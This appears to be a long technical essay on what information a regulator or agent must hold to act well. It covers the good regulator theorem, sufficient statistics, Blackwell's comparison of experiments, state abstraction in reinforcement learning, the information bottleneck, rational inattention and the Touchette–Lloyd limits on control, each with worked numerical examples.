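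As an alternative, the same post argues that a model of the final outcome is sufficient for maximizing expected utility, but that a model of the utility alone is "minimally sufficient". This is meant to explain why some learning systems succeed without a model of their environment, since they only need good estimates of value. The argument is reasonable for a single fixed goal, but even then the regulator needs less than a model of the utility. At a fixed price of 0.5, the bettor's possible profits have different probabilities after b and after d, so a model of the utility has to distinguish b from d. To play optimally, the bettor only needs to know that buying is the better choice after both.

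When the goal can vary, the bettor needs to know how good each action would be at every possible price. With enough prices, these values determine the posterior. The two results therefore apply to different situations, distinguished by Wentworth's fourth condition. The commenter who partly agreed with the post, presumably Wentworth, didn't say which part of the criticism he accepted.

### Is a relabelled posterior a model?

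Wentworth concludes that M "definitely has to store exactly the posterior", though he allows that the posterior can be encoded in any way. In the example, the bettor could write "red" for 0.2, "green" for 0.6 and "blue" for 0.9, or assign the same three words in any other order. For larger problems, the labels could be the output of a cipher. Similar posteriors needn't have similar labels, and arithmetic on the labels needn't correspond to anything in probability theory. Wentworth calls M "isomorphic" to the posterior, but as in the 1970 paper, the word doesn't imply any shared structure.

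The labels can also naturally be read as instructions for the two prices: "red" means "never buy", "green" means "buy only at 0.5" and "blue" means "buy at either price". Somebody could give the bettor these instructions without mentioning probabilities. If the probability after b and c were 0.7 instead of 0.6, the same three labels would lead to the same optimal actions, so nobody could tell from the labels or the bettor's behaviour at these prices which number is right. Someone can identify the posterior from M only if they already know which posterior belongs to each label.

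One commenter made a similar point to Wentworth and suggested that the whole regulator encodes the posterior, because M has to be combined with the rule that turns M and Y into actions. For example, if a bettor with "green" in memory would buy at any price below 0.6 and refuse at any price above it, the posterior must be 0.6. The posterior can be recovered exactly only if the rule covers enough prices. If it covers only 0.5 and 0.75, and the bettor buys at the first and refuses at the second, the posterior could be anywhere between them.

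Still, this M is a much better candidate for a model than a mapping from states to actions. A constant memory, like the fixed putter, fails when the posterior has more than one value, and a complete copy of X fails when some observations share a posterior. The theorem also supports an inference that Conant and Ashby wanted but couldn't prove. Someone who knows the code can work out from the regulator's memory what its observations implied about the system. Since S can be a future event, such as the result of a race, M can amount to a forecast.

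As with the earlier theorems, though, the regulator may get the forecast from a table that someone else prepared.

### Near-optimal agents in unknown environments

Two recent papers prove related results without requiring exact optimality. *General agents contain world models* (2025) considers an agent whose regret, meaning its shortfall from the best possible performance, is bounded over a wide range of goals. It shows how to use the agent's policy to recover an approximate model of how the environment changes. The paper dismisses the 1970 theorem on the ground that a deterministic policy isn't meaningful evidence of a model. As in Wentworth's theorem, the result depends on the variety of goals. But the model is recovered from the agent's choices across those goals, so the result doesn't identify a particular part of the agent that stores it.

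Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) again consider memory in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* Their agent acts repeatedly in one of several domains, which differ in how actions change the state. It sees the state but not the domain, so it has to infer the domain from its history. Its memory is a function of that history, and its action depends only on the memory and the current goal. The goal roughly corresponds to Y, although here the agent knows it from the start.

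Their first theorem concerns two domains that call for different actions given the same state and goal. Yamin and colleagues require the domains' sets of good actions to be disjoint, because if the sets overlapped, the agent could use a shared action in both domains and wouldn't need to tell them apart, as with the bettor facing a price of 0.6. Every action in a domain's set must also be better in that domain than every action outside it by at least a gap g. Finally, every good enough policy must reach the critical state at a time t with probability at least ρ.

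Suppose the agent's value is within ε of the best possible in every domain. The theorem then limits how similar its memories can be when it reaches the critical state in the two domains. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If t is the same in both domains, the distance between the two distributions of memories is at least

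1 − 2ε/(ργᵗg),

where γ is the discount factor, by which each step of delay reduces the value of a reward. For example, let γ be 0.99, t be 10 and g be 1, and suppose that good policies always reach the state. An agent within 0.1 of the best possible value must have memories at least 0.78 apart. The guarantee disappears when ε reaches about 0.45.

The proof is a quantitative version of the second direction of Wentworth's proof. An agent that is close to optimal can only rarely choose a bad action in the critical state, so it must usually choose from one set in the first domain and from the other set in the second. Its choice depends only on memory and goal, and the goal is the same, so the memories must usually differ. The requirement also applies to each domain separately, so the agent can't neglect one because it is rare.

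This theorem shows only that the memory distinguishes certain domains. A second theorem concludes that someone could use the memory to decode an approximate distribution of the next state after each action. It assumes that the memory contains enough information to predict the values of many "probe" goals, each of which amounts to a bet on the next state. If these predictions are off by at most ε₁, and the probes match the properties of interest to within ε₂, the decoder's error is at most 2(ε₁ + ε₂). The assumption is close to the conclusion, since accurate values for enough bets on the next state already determine a probability distribution over it. Wentworth's theorem requires less of the regulator, which must make the right choices but need not predict values accurately.

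Yamin and colleagues illustrate both theorems in a small simulated maze. A corridor leads to a fork, with the goal at the end of the upper or lower arm. In half the domains, the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. An agent that commits to a guess succeeds half the time. After training, an agent without memory succeeded in 19% of trials, because it often hesitated at the fork until time ran out. Agents with some form of memory succeeded in 75% to 88%, and a memoryless agent that was given the domain succeeded every time.

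The researchers then tried to predict the domain from each agent's internal state at the fork. On the first visit, the predictions were no better than chance for any agent. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the predictions were 97% to 100% accurate for the agents with memory and still at chance for the agent without it.

These results fit the general idea, but they don't quite test the first theorem. The best policy for someone who knows the controls passes the fork only once, so the theorem applies to the first visit. Nothing in the corridor has revealed the domain by then, so no memory could distinguish the two domains. Therefore no agent in this maze can be as close to optimal as the theorem requires. The theorem measures the shortfall against a policy suited to the actual domain, so it constrains an agent only if the agent can find out which domain it is in before the critical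 choice.

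## Which information a decision needs

How much of an observation a regulator has to keep depends on what it will use the observation for. It needs everything the observation reveals about the system to predict that system as well as possible, but it often needs much less to choose the best action in a single decision.

### Sufficient statistics

A statistic is any function T(X) of the observation X. It is sufficient for S if it keeps everything that X reveals about S:

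P(S|T(X)) = P(S|X).

Suppose a coin's probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, and let X be the sequence of results from ten tosses. The number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the results is no evidence about the coin. A sufficient statistic is minimal if every other sufficient statistic determines it. The number of heads is also minimal, since each count leads to a different posterior.

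Whether a statistic is sufficient depends on the question. If the question is whether the coin is fair, three heads in ten flips is as strong evidence as seven, so the distance of the count from five is sufficient. This distance has six possible values instead of the count's eleven.

A bet can need even less information. Someone betting at even odds on whether the coin is fair should bet that it is after four, five or six heads and bet against it otherwise, so they only need to know whether the number of heads is in that range. In general, a statistic is sufficient for a decision problem if some policy that uses only that statistic achieves the highest expected utility possible with X.

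The minimal sufficient statistic for the state is unique up to relabelling because it is always equivalent to the posterior. A single decision may have several minimal sufficient statistics. At a price of 0.6, for example, the horse bettor can group b and c with either a or d, and neither grouping determines the other.

An exercise in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) shows that evidence about the state can be worthless for a decision. The state S is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the regulator has to guess it using a sensor that is right 75% of the time. A second, independent reading raises the information about S from 0.189 bits to 0.332 bits, but the regulator's guess is still right only 75% of the time. If the readings agree, the regulator keeps its first guess, and if they disagree, 0 and 1 are equally likely, so changing the guess doesn't help.

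The second reading becomes valuable if the stakes change. Suppose a right guess wins 1, a wrong guess loses 4, and the regulator may decline to guess. With one reading, it should always decline. With two readings, it should guess only when they agree, which happens five times in eight, and each of those guesses earns 0.5 on average.

The regulator could also keep the original stakes and choose a different second sensor. Suppose the first reading is 1, and the second sensor always reads 1 in state 1 but reads 0 half the time in state 0. A second reading of 0 then proves the first reading wrong. If the regulator uses the mirror image of this sensor after a first reading of 0, its guess is right 87.5% of the time.

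### Blackwell's theorem

The statistician David Blackwell asked when one source of information is better than another for every decision. He called any source of information, such as a sensor, an experiment, and described it by the probability P(X|S) of each observation X in each state S.

An experiment X′ is a garbling of X if someone could produce it by adding noise to X without looking at the system again. In symbols,

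P(x′|s) = Σₓ g(x′|x) P(x|s),

where g(x′|x) is the probability of turning x into x′, and is the same in every state. Blackwell's theorem is that X is at least as good as X′ in every decision problem exactly when X′ is a garbling of X.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, proved that a garbling of an experiment is never better than the original, for any number of states. He proved the converse only for two states and didn't know whether it held in general. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gave a new proof without that restriction.

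The first direction holds because, if X′ is a garbling of X, a regulator that sees X can add the noise itself and then follow any policy designed for X′. In every state, it takes each action with the same probability as a regulator that sees X′, so its expected utility is the same whatever the goal. Its best policy for X must do at least as well. The argument also works when the goal is a low outcome entropy, H(Z), because the same action probabilities lead to the same distribution of outcomes.

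For the converse, *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* adapts a proof from de Oliveira's *Blackwell's informativeness theorem using diagrams* (2018). Suppose X′ is not a garbling of X. Let the available actions be the possible readings of X′, and let a regulator that sees X′ announce its reading. A regulator that sees X can't match the probabilities of these announcements in every state, because that would make X′ a garbling of X.

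Each pattern of behaviour p(R|S) is a point in space. The patterns available with X form a convex set, since a regulator can randomize between policies, and the announcing pattern lies outside it. Because the set is also closed, a flat surface can separate it from that point. The surface's coefficients assign a number v(r, s) to each action and state, and Σ v(r, s) p(r|s) is higher for the announcing pattern than for any pattern available with X. If v is the payoff and all states are equally likely, a regulator with X′ can therefore get a higher expected payoff than any regulator with X. So if X′ never allows a higher expected payoff than X, X′ must be a garbling of X.

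The payoffs v may be nothing like those of a real regulator, whose actions have fixed effects and whose goals may be few. Most regulators therefore don't need information that is better in every problem. The theorem does fit the regulator's fixed p(S), because *A Proof of Blackwell's Theorem* establishes a stronger version in which the prior and the set of actions are fixed and only the utility varies.

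### Comparing sensors

Let S be 0 or 1. One sensor errs 10% of the time and another errs 20% of the time, whichever state the system is in. If someone flips the better sensor's reading with probability 0.125, the result is wrong with probability

0.1 × 0.875 + 0.9 × 0.125 = 0.2.

The worse sensor is therefore a garbling of the better one, so no decision-maker who can have only one of them should prefer the worse one. Reproducing the better sensor's reading from the worse sensor's would require flipping the latter with a probability of −1/6, which is impossible.

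The worse sensor can still help someone who has both, because garbling compares the sensors' separate error rates and doesn't describe whether their errors are correlated. If the errors are independent and the states equally likely, the better sensor alone gives a posterior of 0.9 for the state it indicates. Agreement from the other sensor raises this to 0.973, and disagreement lowers it to 0.692. If the worse sensor's reading is just the better sensor's reading with noise added, it adds no information.

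With three states, sensors often have no ranking. Let S be 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability. Sensor A reveals whether S = 1, and sensor B reveals whether S = 2. Each provides 0.918 bits about S. The following table gives the probability of winning two bets, each of which requires a yes or no answer:

| | No sensor | Sensor A | Sensor B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is S equal to 1?** | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| **Is S equal to 2?** | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |

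Each sensor guarantees a win on one bet and is worthless for the other, so neither sensor can be a garbling of the other. Both provide the same number of bits, so comparing bit counts doesn't help in choosing between them.

An observation that carries more bits about the state can even lead to a lower payoff. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which one observation carries 0.656 bits about a three-valued state and another carries 0.311 bits. Under one payoff function, the average payoff is 3/8 with the first observation and 1/2 with the second. The first observation is good at detecting a state in which every action has a payoff of zero, which doesn't help in choosing an action.

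A garbling never has more mutual information with S than the original does. But as Rauh and colleagues point out, a channel can carry fewer bits than another for every distribution of S without being a garbling of it. Suppose S has two states, and a sensor's display is blank 40% of the time and always right otherwise. When the states are equally likely, this sensor provides 0.6 bits, compared with 0.531 for the sensor that errs 10% of the time, and it also provides more for any other prior that leaves S uncertain. Yet a regulator that has to guess between equally likely states is right 80% of the time with the blank sensor and 90% with the other. If a wrong guess is disastrous and the regulator may decline to guess, the blank sensor is better.

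Blackwell noticed that his ordering is fragile when there are more than two states. Take a warning light that comes on with probability 0, 0.5 and 1 in states 1, 2 and 3. A light with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 is a garbling of it, but one with 0.25, 0.51 and 0.75 is not, because adding noise to the original always keeps the middle probability halfway between the other two. The failure hardly matters in practice, because adding noise to the original can match the 0.51 light exactly in states 1 and 3 and to within 0.01 in state 2. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the 0.51 light can therefore improve the expected payoff by at most 0.01.

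Taking many readings doesn't remove the difficulty. Mu, Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz conjectured that a list of conditions was enough for one experiment to dominate another in large samples. In *Blackwell Boundaries*, Liu (2026) gives a pair of experiments with three states and two possible readings that meets those conditions. The experiment that the conjecture predicts will dominate even has the larger Kullback–Leibler divergence between every ordered pair of states, but it doesn't dominate at any sample size.

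### What a regulator has to keep

A memory M is a function of the observation X, so it is a deterministic garbling of X. If a regulator that has only M must do as well as one that has X in every decision problem, then by Blackwell's theorem X must also be a garbling of M. This means that someone who has only M must be able to generate imitation observations with the right probabilities in every state.

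In the coin example, anyone who knows only that seven of the ten tosses were heads can write down seven heads and three tails in a random order. This sequence probably differs from the real one, but it is equally good evidence about the coin.

If X and M are garblings of each other, they carry the same information about S. So M is sufficient and determines the posterior. Wentworth's memory theorem reaches the same conclusion and requires only a rich enough set of problems.

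A regulator with one fixed goal needs to keep only the distinctions that change its best action, like the bettor who faces a single price. Success at a single task is therefore not enough to prove that a regulator has a full posterior.

### Decisions over time

A regulator that acts repeatedly also needs to know what its actions will lead to. De Oliveira uses adapted garbling to extend Blackwell's theorem to information that arrives in stages. Roughly, anyone imitating the worse source at a given moment can use the better source's readings up to that moment, but not later ones.

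Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, have studied a similar question about states. They ask which states an agent can treat as one, a simplification known as state abstraction. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, organized the earlier proposals into five types. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a repeated decision problem in which the agent sees the state.) From the most demanding to the least, two states may merge if they share:

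1. the same rewards and the same chances of reaching each merged state, for every action;
2. the same value for every action under every policy;
3. the same value for every action, assuming the best choices afterwards;
4. the same best action, with the same value;
5. the same best action.

The last condition corresponds to sufficiency for a single decision, but over a sequence of decisions, a description that meets it can contain enough information to follow a good policy but too little to find one. Suppose a robot enters either a red room or a blue room and then pulls or pushes a lever. Pulling gives a reward of 10 in the red room and 1 in the blue room, while pushing gives none in either. Entering the red room subtracts 1. Since pulling is best in both rooms, the last condition allows a description that merges them. A robot that already has the best policy can still enter the red room,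 pull the lever and get a total of 9. But a robot that plans with the merged description expects the same reward in either room, so it enters the blue one to avoid the deduction and gets 1.

*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers a similar danger when an agent merges whole histories. Marcus Hutter had earlier proposed merging histories only if they shared an optimal action. The 2021 work requires them to share all their near-optimal actions. It conjectures, without proving, that an agent can then plan safely with the merged histories.

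States rarely match exactly in practice. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (2017) therefore relaxes two of the five conditions, those on the model and on optimal action values, so that similar states can merge.

A model can also leave things out. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, 2020) calls two models value equivalent if they give the same Bellman updates for a chosen set of policies and functions. A Bellman update takes a function that scores states and returns the expected immediate reward plus the discounted average score of the next state.

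Suppose the next state is 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and v scores these states 0, 1 and 2. The average score is 1. A model that always predicts state 2 also gives 1, so if it gets the rewards right, it is value equivalent for this v even though its prediction is wrong two times in three. A second function that scores the states 1, 0 and 1 reveals the error, since the true average is 2/3 and the model gives 0. If the set includes every function, only a model with the true probabilities is value equivalent.

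Grimm argues that the principle explains the success of several learning systems, including the game-playing program MuZero. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) develops the idea further. It criticizes the usual methods of learning a model for ignoring the model's purpose, which may result in modeling irrelevant parts of the environment.

When the agent can't see the state, it needs a summary of its history. A summary that meets Sinha and Mahajan's two conditions is often called an information state, and what it must contain depends on the criterion of success. In worst-case control, the aim is to limit the greatest possible cost, however improbable. *Worst-Case Control and Learning Using Partial Observations Over an Infinite Time-Horizon* (2023) identifies a class of problems in which the set of states that are still possible is enough. For a controller that relies on this set, the sensors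 that err 10% and 20% of the time are equally useless because neither can rule out a state, but the sensor with the blank display rules one out whenever it gives a reading.

An approximate information state meets the two conditions only roughly. Suppose it predicts expected rewards to within ε and the distribution of its own next value to within δ. If α is the largest error in the values the agent calculates, then

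α ≤ ε + γ(Kδ + α), and so α ≤ (ε + γKδ)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount factor and K measures how much the values vary between summaries. Small errors accumulate over time. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0, an error of 0.01 in each reward can become an error of 1 in the total. Subramanian and Mahajan published bounds for such summaries in 2019, and *Scalable Policy-Based RL Algorithms for POMDPs* (2025) modifies their proof to obtain a tighter one.

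## Trading payoff against information

Exact optimality can require information that adds little to the payoff, like the detail the horse bettor had to store for a price that rarely came up. Deciding when to accept a lower payoff depends on knowing the minimum information needed for each level of payoff.

### Relevant information

Polani, Nehaniv and colleagues call this amount "relevant information" in *Relevant Information in Optimized Persistence vs. Progeny Strategies*. Let U(s, r) be the payoff of action r in state s. The relevant information for a target payoff u is the smallest mutual information I(S;R) among all policies p(r|s) whose expected payoff is at least u.

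If one action is best in every state, as with the fixed putter, the highest payoff requires 0 bits. If each state has a single best action, different from that of every other state, it requires the full H(S). When some states have several equally good best actions, the requirement lies between these two values. Suppose that two states are equally likely, and that state 1 has a single best action while state 2 has two, one of which is the same as in state 1. A regulator that tosses a coin to choose between the two in state 2 carries 0.311 bits about the state. It could get the same payoff with 0 bits by taking the shared action in both states.

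Polani and colleagues explain the need for a target payoff with a quiz show. A contestant chooses between two doors, one hiding 100,000 units and the other nothing. Always choosing the right door takes 1 bit of information. If the other door hides 99,999 units, always choosing the better door still takes 1 bit, but a contestant willing to lose half a unit on average needs none.

Relevant information differs from the older "value of information", which is the payoff someone gains by learning something. Learning which door is better is worth 50,000 units in the original show and half a unit in the altered one, although it takes 1 bit in both.

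### The best policy at a given price

Instead of setting a target, a designer can put a price on information and maximize

E[U] − I(S;R)/β.

The formulas here are simpler if the information I is measured in nats (1 nat is about 1.443 bits). Each nat then carries a penalty of 1/β units of payoff.

Let p(r) be the overall frequency with which the regulator takes action r, and let q be any distribution over actions. The divergence D(p(·|s)‖q), averaged over the states, equals I(S;R) + D(p‖q), so it is never less than I(S;R) and equals it when q = p. To find the best policy, the designer can therefore replace I(S;R) with this average and optimize q and the policy together.

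With q fixed, each state contributes its own term:

Σᵣ p(r|s) [U(s,r) − (1/β) ln(p(r|s)/q(r))] = (1/β) [ln Z(s) − D(p(·|s)‖p\*(·|s))],

where p\*(r|s) = q(r) exp(βU(s,r))/Z(s), and Z(s) is the number that makes these probabilities sum to 1. Only the divergence on the right depends on the policy, and it is zero exactly when the policy is p\*. Setting q equal to p(r) gives

p(r|s) = p(r) exp(βU(s,r)) / Z(s).

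The factor p(r) is the regulator's mix of actions averaged over all states. The exponential shifts this mix towards actions with high payoffs in the current state, and β controls how far. As β approaches 0, the penalty on using information outweighs any gain in payoff, and the regulator uses the same mix in every state. As β grows without limit, the regulator takes only the best actions in each state.

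The formula doesn't give the policy directly, because the p(r) on its right side depends on the policy. Blahut and Arimoto published the standard solution in 1972. The designer guesses a p(r) that gives every action some probability, calculates p(r|s) from the formula, averages the result over the states to get a new p(r), and repeats. Neither the calculation nor the averaging can lower the objective, which converges to its maximum. *Systems of bounded rational agents with information-theoretic constraints* (2018) applies this algorithm to decision-making.

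### Matching a coin

Let S be a fair coin, and let the regulator earn 1 for naming the side it shows and 0 otherwise. By symmetry, p(r) is one half for each side, so the regulator is right with probability e^β/(e^β + 1). At β = ln 9, this probability is 0.9. The algorithm approaches p(r) = 1/2 quickly even from a poor guess. If the designer starts with a probability of 0.7 for heads at the same β, the next three values are 0.580, 0.529 and 0.511.

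The table shows the least information that each payoff requires:

| Expected payoff | Bits needed | β |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.405 |
| 0.75 | 0.189 | 1.099 |
| 0.9 | 0.531 | 2.197 |
| 0.99 | 0.919 | 4.595 |
| 1 | 1 | infinite |

Guessing gives a payoff of 0.5 and requires no information. Raising the payoff from 0.5 to 0.6 takes 0.029 bits, while raising it from 0.99 to 1 takes 0.081 bits. β is the slope of the curve of information against payoff, in nats per unit of payoff. At β = ln 9, a regulator that is right nine times in ten has a net payoff of 0.732 after subtracting its information in nats divided by β, compared with 0.685 for perfect matching and 0.5 for guessing.

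Conant and Ashby's simplest regulators never randomize, but this one makes random errors a tenth of the time. No lookup table can match that error rate. A table that ignores the coin has an average payoff of 0.5, one that copies it gets 1 and uses a full bit, and one that inverts it gets 0. When the objective penalizes information use, randomizing gives the regulator options between ignoring the coin and copying it, with intermediate payoffs and information use.

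The same behaviour can come from a poor sensor. If the regulator sees X, which matches the coin nine times in ten, it must follow X every time to earn 0.9. *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents* (2015) penalises such a regulator for I(X;R), the information its action carries about X. This is 1 bit here, although the action carries only 0.531 bits about the coin.

Polani and colleagues calculated the curve for a less symmetrical problem. A colony of cells has to grow to 100 cells before it can reproduce. At each step it invests some of its cells, which double with probability 0.4 and otherwise die, and half of the cells it doesn't invest decay. The best strategy succeeds 28% of the time, averaged over starting sizes, and uses 4.84 bits of information about the colony's current size. A strategy that succeeds 27% of the time uses 1.73 bits, and one that uses almost no information succeeds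 20% of the time.

### Three theories with the same form

Rate–distortion theory, which Shannon founded, deals with how few bits can describe a signal if the reconstruction may contain some error. The designer chooses a distortion function d, which scores how bad each reconstruction is and so determines what the code preserves. The designer then minimizes the mutual information between signal and reconstruction for a given average distortion. If the signal is the state, the reconstruction is the action and d is −U, this is exactly the regulator's problem.

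Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, objected that people often don't know the right distortion function. Nobody can list which features of a sound matter to a listener, for example, but a transcript of the words can indicate them indirectly. Their method therefore preserves information about a second variable. For a regulator that observes X and wants to remember what X reveals about the system, the problem is to minimize

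I(M;X) − βI(M;S).

The solution has the same form as before:

p(m|x) = p(m) exp[−β D(P(S|x)‖P(S|m))] / Z(x).

The divergence between posteriors serves as the distortion function, and it follows from the derivation instead of being assumed. The bottleneck treats two observations with the same posterior identically at every β, so it is a gradual version of the minimal map theorem. *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) motivates the bottleneck by stating that most distributions have no exact minimal sufficient statistic. The posterior is in fact always one, but storing it saves nothing if every observation has a slightly different posterior. In that case, the bottleneck can merge observations whose posteriors are close.

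Preserving information about the state is different from preserving payoff. The horse bettor could remember only whether the inspection result was a, or only whether it was d. Either memory takes 0.81 bits. Remembering a keeps 0.142 bits about the race and remembering d keeps 0.119, so remembering a is better by the bottleneck's criterion. But at a price of 0.75, a bettor who remembers only a earns nothing, while one who remembers only d earns the full 0.0375 per race.

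Rational inattention brings back the decision-maker's own payoff. In *Implications of rational inattention* (2003), the economist Christopher Sims assumed that people's actions can depend on what they observe only through a channel of limited Shannon capacity. He showed that this limit can have effects much like those of an adjustment cost. A shop might therefore be slow to change its prices because its manager is busy, even if changing the price tags costs little. According to *Random Discrete Adjustment* (2017), the decision-maker in this theory receives whichever signal is most valuable for the decision, among all signals that carry no more information than that one. Random choice then follows from the theory, as in the coin example, so economists don't have to assume it.

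Designers of agents built on language models face a similar choice when an agent's record of past steps becomes too long. *FOCUS* (2026) treats shortening the record as a compression problem in which only the information needed for later decisions has to survive. It notes that this is difficult in practice because the relevant mutual information depends on the distribution of the agent's future steps, which nobody can observe directly. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (2025) instead estimates how much information a summary keeps about the original document, given a question. Larger models wrote summaries that kept more information, both in total and per token, but as with the bettor's two memories, more information does not necessarily lead to a better decision.

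### How much of a model a regulator needs

The payoff–information curve supports a weaker and more exact claim than Conant and Ashby's title. A regulator that earns an average payoff of u must take actions that carry at least the relevant information for u. If it acts from a memory M and receives no later evidence about the system, M must carry at least as much, because processing a memory can't add information about the system. The required amount depends on the payoff sought. It is zero if the payoff from guessing the coin is enough, and it is zero for the putter even at the maximum payoff.

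A limit on information also affects which parts of the system a regulator tracks. *Capacity-Constrained Continual Learning* (Wen, Precup and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that estimates a drifting quantity from noisy readings. Without a limit, the agent's best estimate is the posterior mean, which can be computed with a Kalman filter. With a limit on the average information it retains from its history, an optimal agent shrinks this estimate towards zero and adds noise. For a single quantity and a limit of 1 bit, it multiplies the estimate by 0.75, and the extra squared error is a quarter of the estimate's variance.

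If the estimate has two independent components with variances of 16 and 1, the formula assigns the first 2 bits to the component with the larger variance, so an agent with a smaller budget keeps no information about the other.

In *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Wu and the cognitive scientist Chris Sims penalized an agent for I(S;R) as it learned by trial and error. They tested it on two grids, one with holes in the ice and one with a cliff. A larger penalty led to simpler policies and lower rewards, but the agent's actions still depended closely on its position near the holes and along the cliff, where mistakes had serious consequences. When the researchers switched the agent through 20 variants of each grid, a larger penalty reduced the immediate loss of reward after a switch but also lowered the reward the agent eventually reached.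 The loss may have been smaller partly because a worse policy earns less reward to begin with.

Wu and Sims also predict that simpler policies allow faster reactions. But in their simulations they define reaction time as a constant plus the divergence of the agent's policy in the current state from its habit, so the prediction follows from their formula and still needs to be compared with human reaction times.

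All these budgets count only the information the regulator gains while it runs. They leave out whatever somebody had to know to design its policy. Wen and colleagues, for example, give their agent the system's exact dynamics without counting that information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure this design knowledge. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, in which every set of transition probabilities is equally likely beforehand, and a goal that rewards some states more than others.

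In almost every such environment, exactly one policy without memory or randomness is optimal. There are mⁿ of these policies, and swapping the effects of actions turns an environment that suits one policy into an environment that suits another. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of environments, and learning which one is optimal gives

log₂ mⁿ = n log₂ m bits

about the environment. With three states and two actions this is 3 bits.

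A policy that takes action 1 in every state also gives 3 bits about the environment, even though its actions carry no information about the present state. A regulator's policy can therefore be informative about its environment even if the regulator needs no information while it runs. An observer gets the 3 bits only if they know the policy is optimal. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about what form knowledge of the environment takes inside an agent, and they leave open how many bits a nearly optimal policy would give.

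### Computing cost and structure

A common objection is that mutual information doesn't measure how hard an action is to compute. Let S be the product of two 300-digit primes, and let the regulator receive a payoff of 1 for naming the last digit of the smaller prime. The answer is 1, 3, 7 or 9, so it carries at most 2 bits, but nobody knows a practical way to find it. Copying S takes nearly 2,000 bits but almost no computation. As *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) points out, Shannon's measures describe observers with unlimited computing power.

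The action can also carry fewer bits than the regulator had to read to choose it. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two machines needs stopping, and a second fair coin decides which of two buttons controls which machine. The right button is a single bit, but the regulator has to know both results to find it. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) criticizes the usual information cost in economics for this reason, because it counts only the information in the recommended action and not what someone had to learn to construct it.

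Defenders can reply that mutual information is a lower limit. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) describes the payoff–information curve as a frontier that no decision process can pass, whatever its internal workings. Such limits can constrain real memories. *Few Batches or Little Memory, But Not Both* (2026) considers a learner choosing among K slot machines with unknown payouts. To come close to the best guaranteed performance, the learner must acquire on the order of K bits about which machines are good. If it plays in B batches and keeps W bits of memory between them, it can carry forward at most BW bits in total. With 1,000 machines and a 10-bit memory, it therefore needs on the order of 100 batches.

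*Back to Bits* (2025) goes further and proposes measuring computational work by the mutual information between inputs and outputs. The prime example counts strongly against this, because by that measure copying the number is about a thousand times as much work as finding the digit.

A regulator that makes one decision at a time may be unable to reach even the lower limit. To match the coin with probability 0.75, it could look at half of the tosses and guess the rest, which takes half a bit per toss. If it sees three tosses before it has to act, it can store which side came up more often and name that side three times, which achieves the same probability with a third of a bit per toss. Longer blocks can approach the 0.189 bits in the table. In *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, Tishby and Polani therefore expect the coding interpretation to be exact only when an agent repeats its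 task indefinitely or shares its capacity among many decisions.

The objection about structure is harder to answer with a lower limit, because a memory that stores the posterior in plain figures has the same mutual information with the system as one that stores it in cipher. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) moves from what a representation encodes to how, by counting only the information that a chosen family of predictors can extract. If the family contains only simple predictors, the ciphered memory may have almost no usable information. But deciphering it would then create usable information without any new observation, and the amount a regulator has would depend on which predictors the observer allows.

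## Causal structure and how many bits control requires

Mutual information is symmetric. If a regulator's action carries 1 bit of information about the system's state, the state carries 1 bit about the action. Mutual information therefore doesn't show which one influences the other, or whether something else influences both. A causal diagram adds this information with arrows, each drawn from one variable to another that it directly influences.

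### What the arrows permit

In the versions of the theorem without late information, arrows run from S and R to Z, because the state and the action together produce the outcome. The versions differ in what the regulator sees:

- **The state:** an arrow runs from S to R. The designer can choose any policy p(R|S), as Conant and Ashby assumed.
- **A cause of the state:** arrows run from X to both S and R, with none between S and R. The designer can choose any policy p(R|X), but the regulator can't react to anything else that affects S.
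- **Nothing:** no arrow runs into R. The designer can only choose how often the regulator takes each action, so I(S;R) is 0.

A regulator that sees the state and one that sees its cause can behave identically until the link between cause and state changes. Suppose the cause X is a fair coin and the state S always equals X. Either regulator can have 1 bit of information about S and take the right action every time. If a fault makes S random and independent of X, the regulator that sees S still succeeds, while the one that sees X is right only half the time. Similarly, a pilot who reacts only to storm clouds won't react to turbulence from another aircraft.

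### The Touchette–Lloyd theorem

In 2000, Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a limit on how much a regulator can gain from sensing. They measure success by how far the system's entropy falls, so S here is the system's state before the action and Z is its state afterwards. M is the regulator's internal state, which stores its reading of S and selects its action. The theorem is

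H(S) − H(Z) ≤ B + I(S;M).

The left side is the entropy the regulator removes, and I(S;M) is the information its reading gives about the initial state. B is the most entropy a regulator could remove by taking the same action every time without looking at its reading. This maximum ranges over all available actions and all distributions of S, not only the actual one. A blind regulator can't do better by choosing its action at random, because entropy is concave.

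The proof that Touchette and Lloyd gave in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* in 2004 treats a regulator that senses as a collection of blind ones. Whenever the reading is m, the state has the distribution P(S|m) and the regulator takes the same action. It is in the same position as a blind regulator whose system started with that distribution, so

H(S|m) − H(Z|m) ≤ B.

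The average over all readings is H(S|M) − H(Z|M) ≤ B. Knowing M can't raise the entropy of Z on average, so

H(Z) ≥ H(Z|M) ≥ H(S|M) − B.

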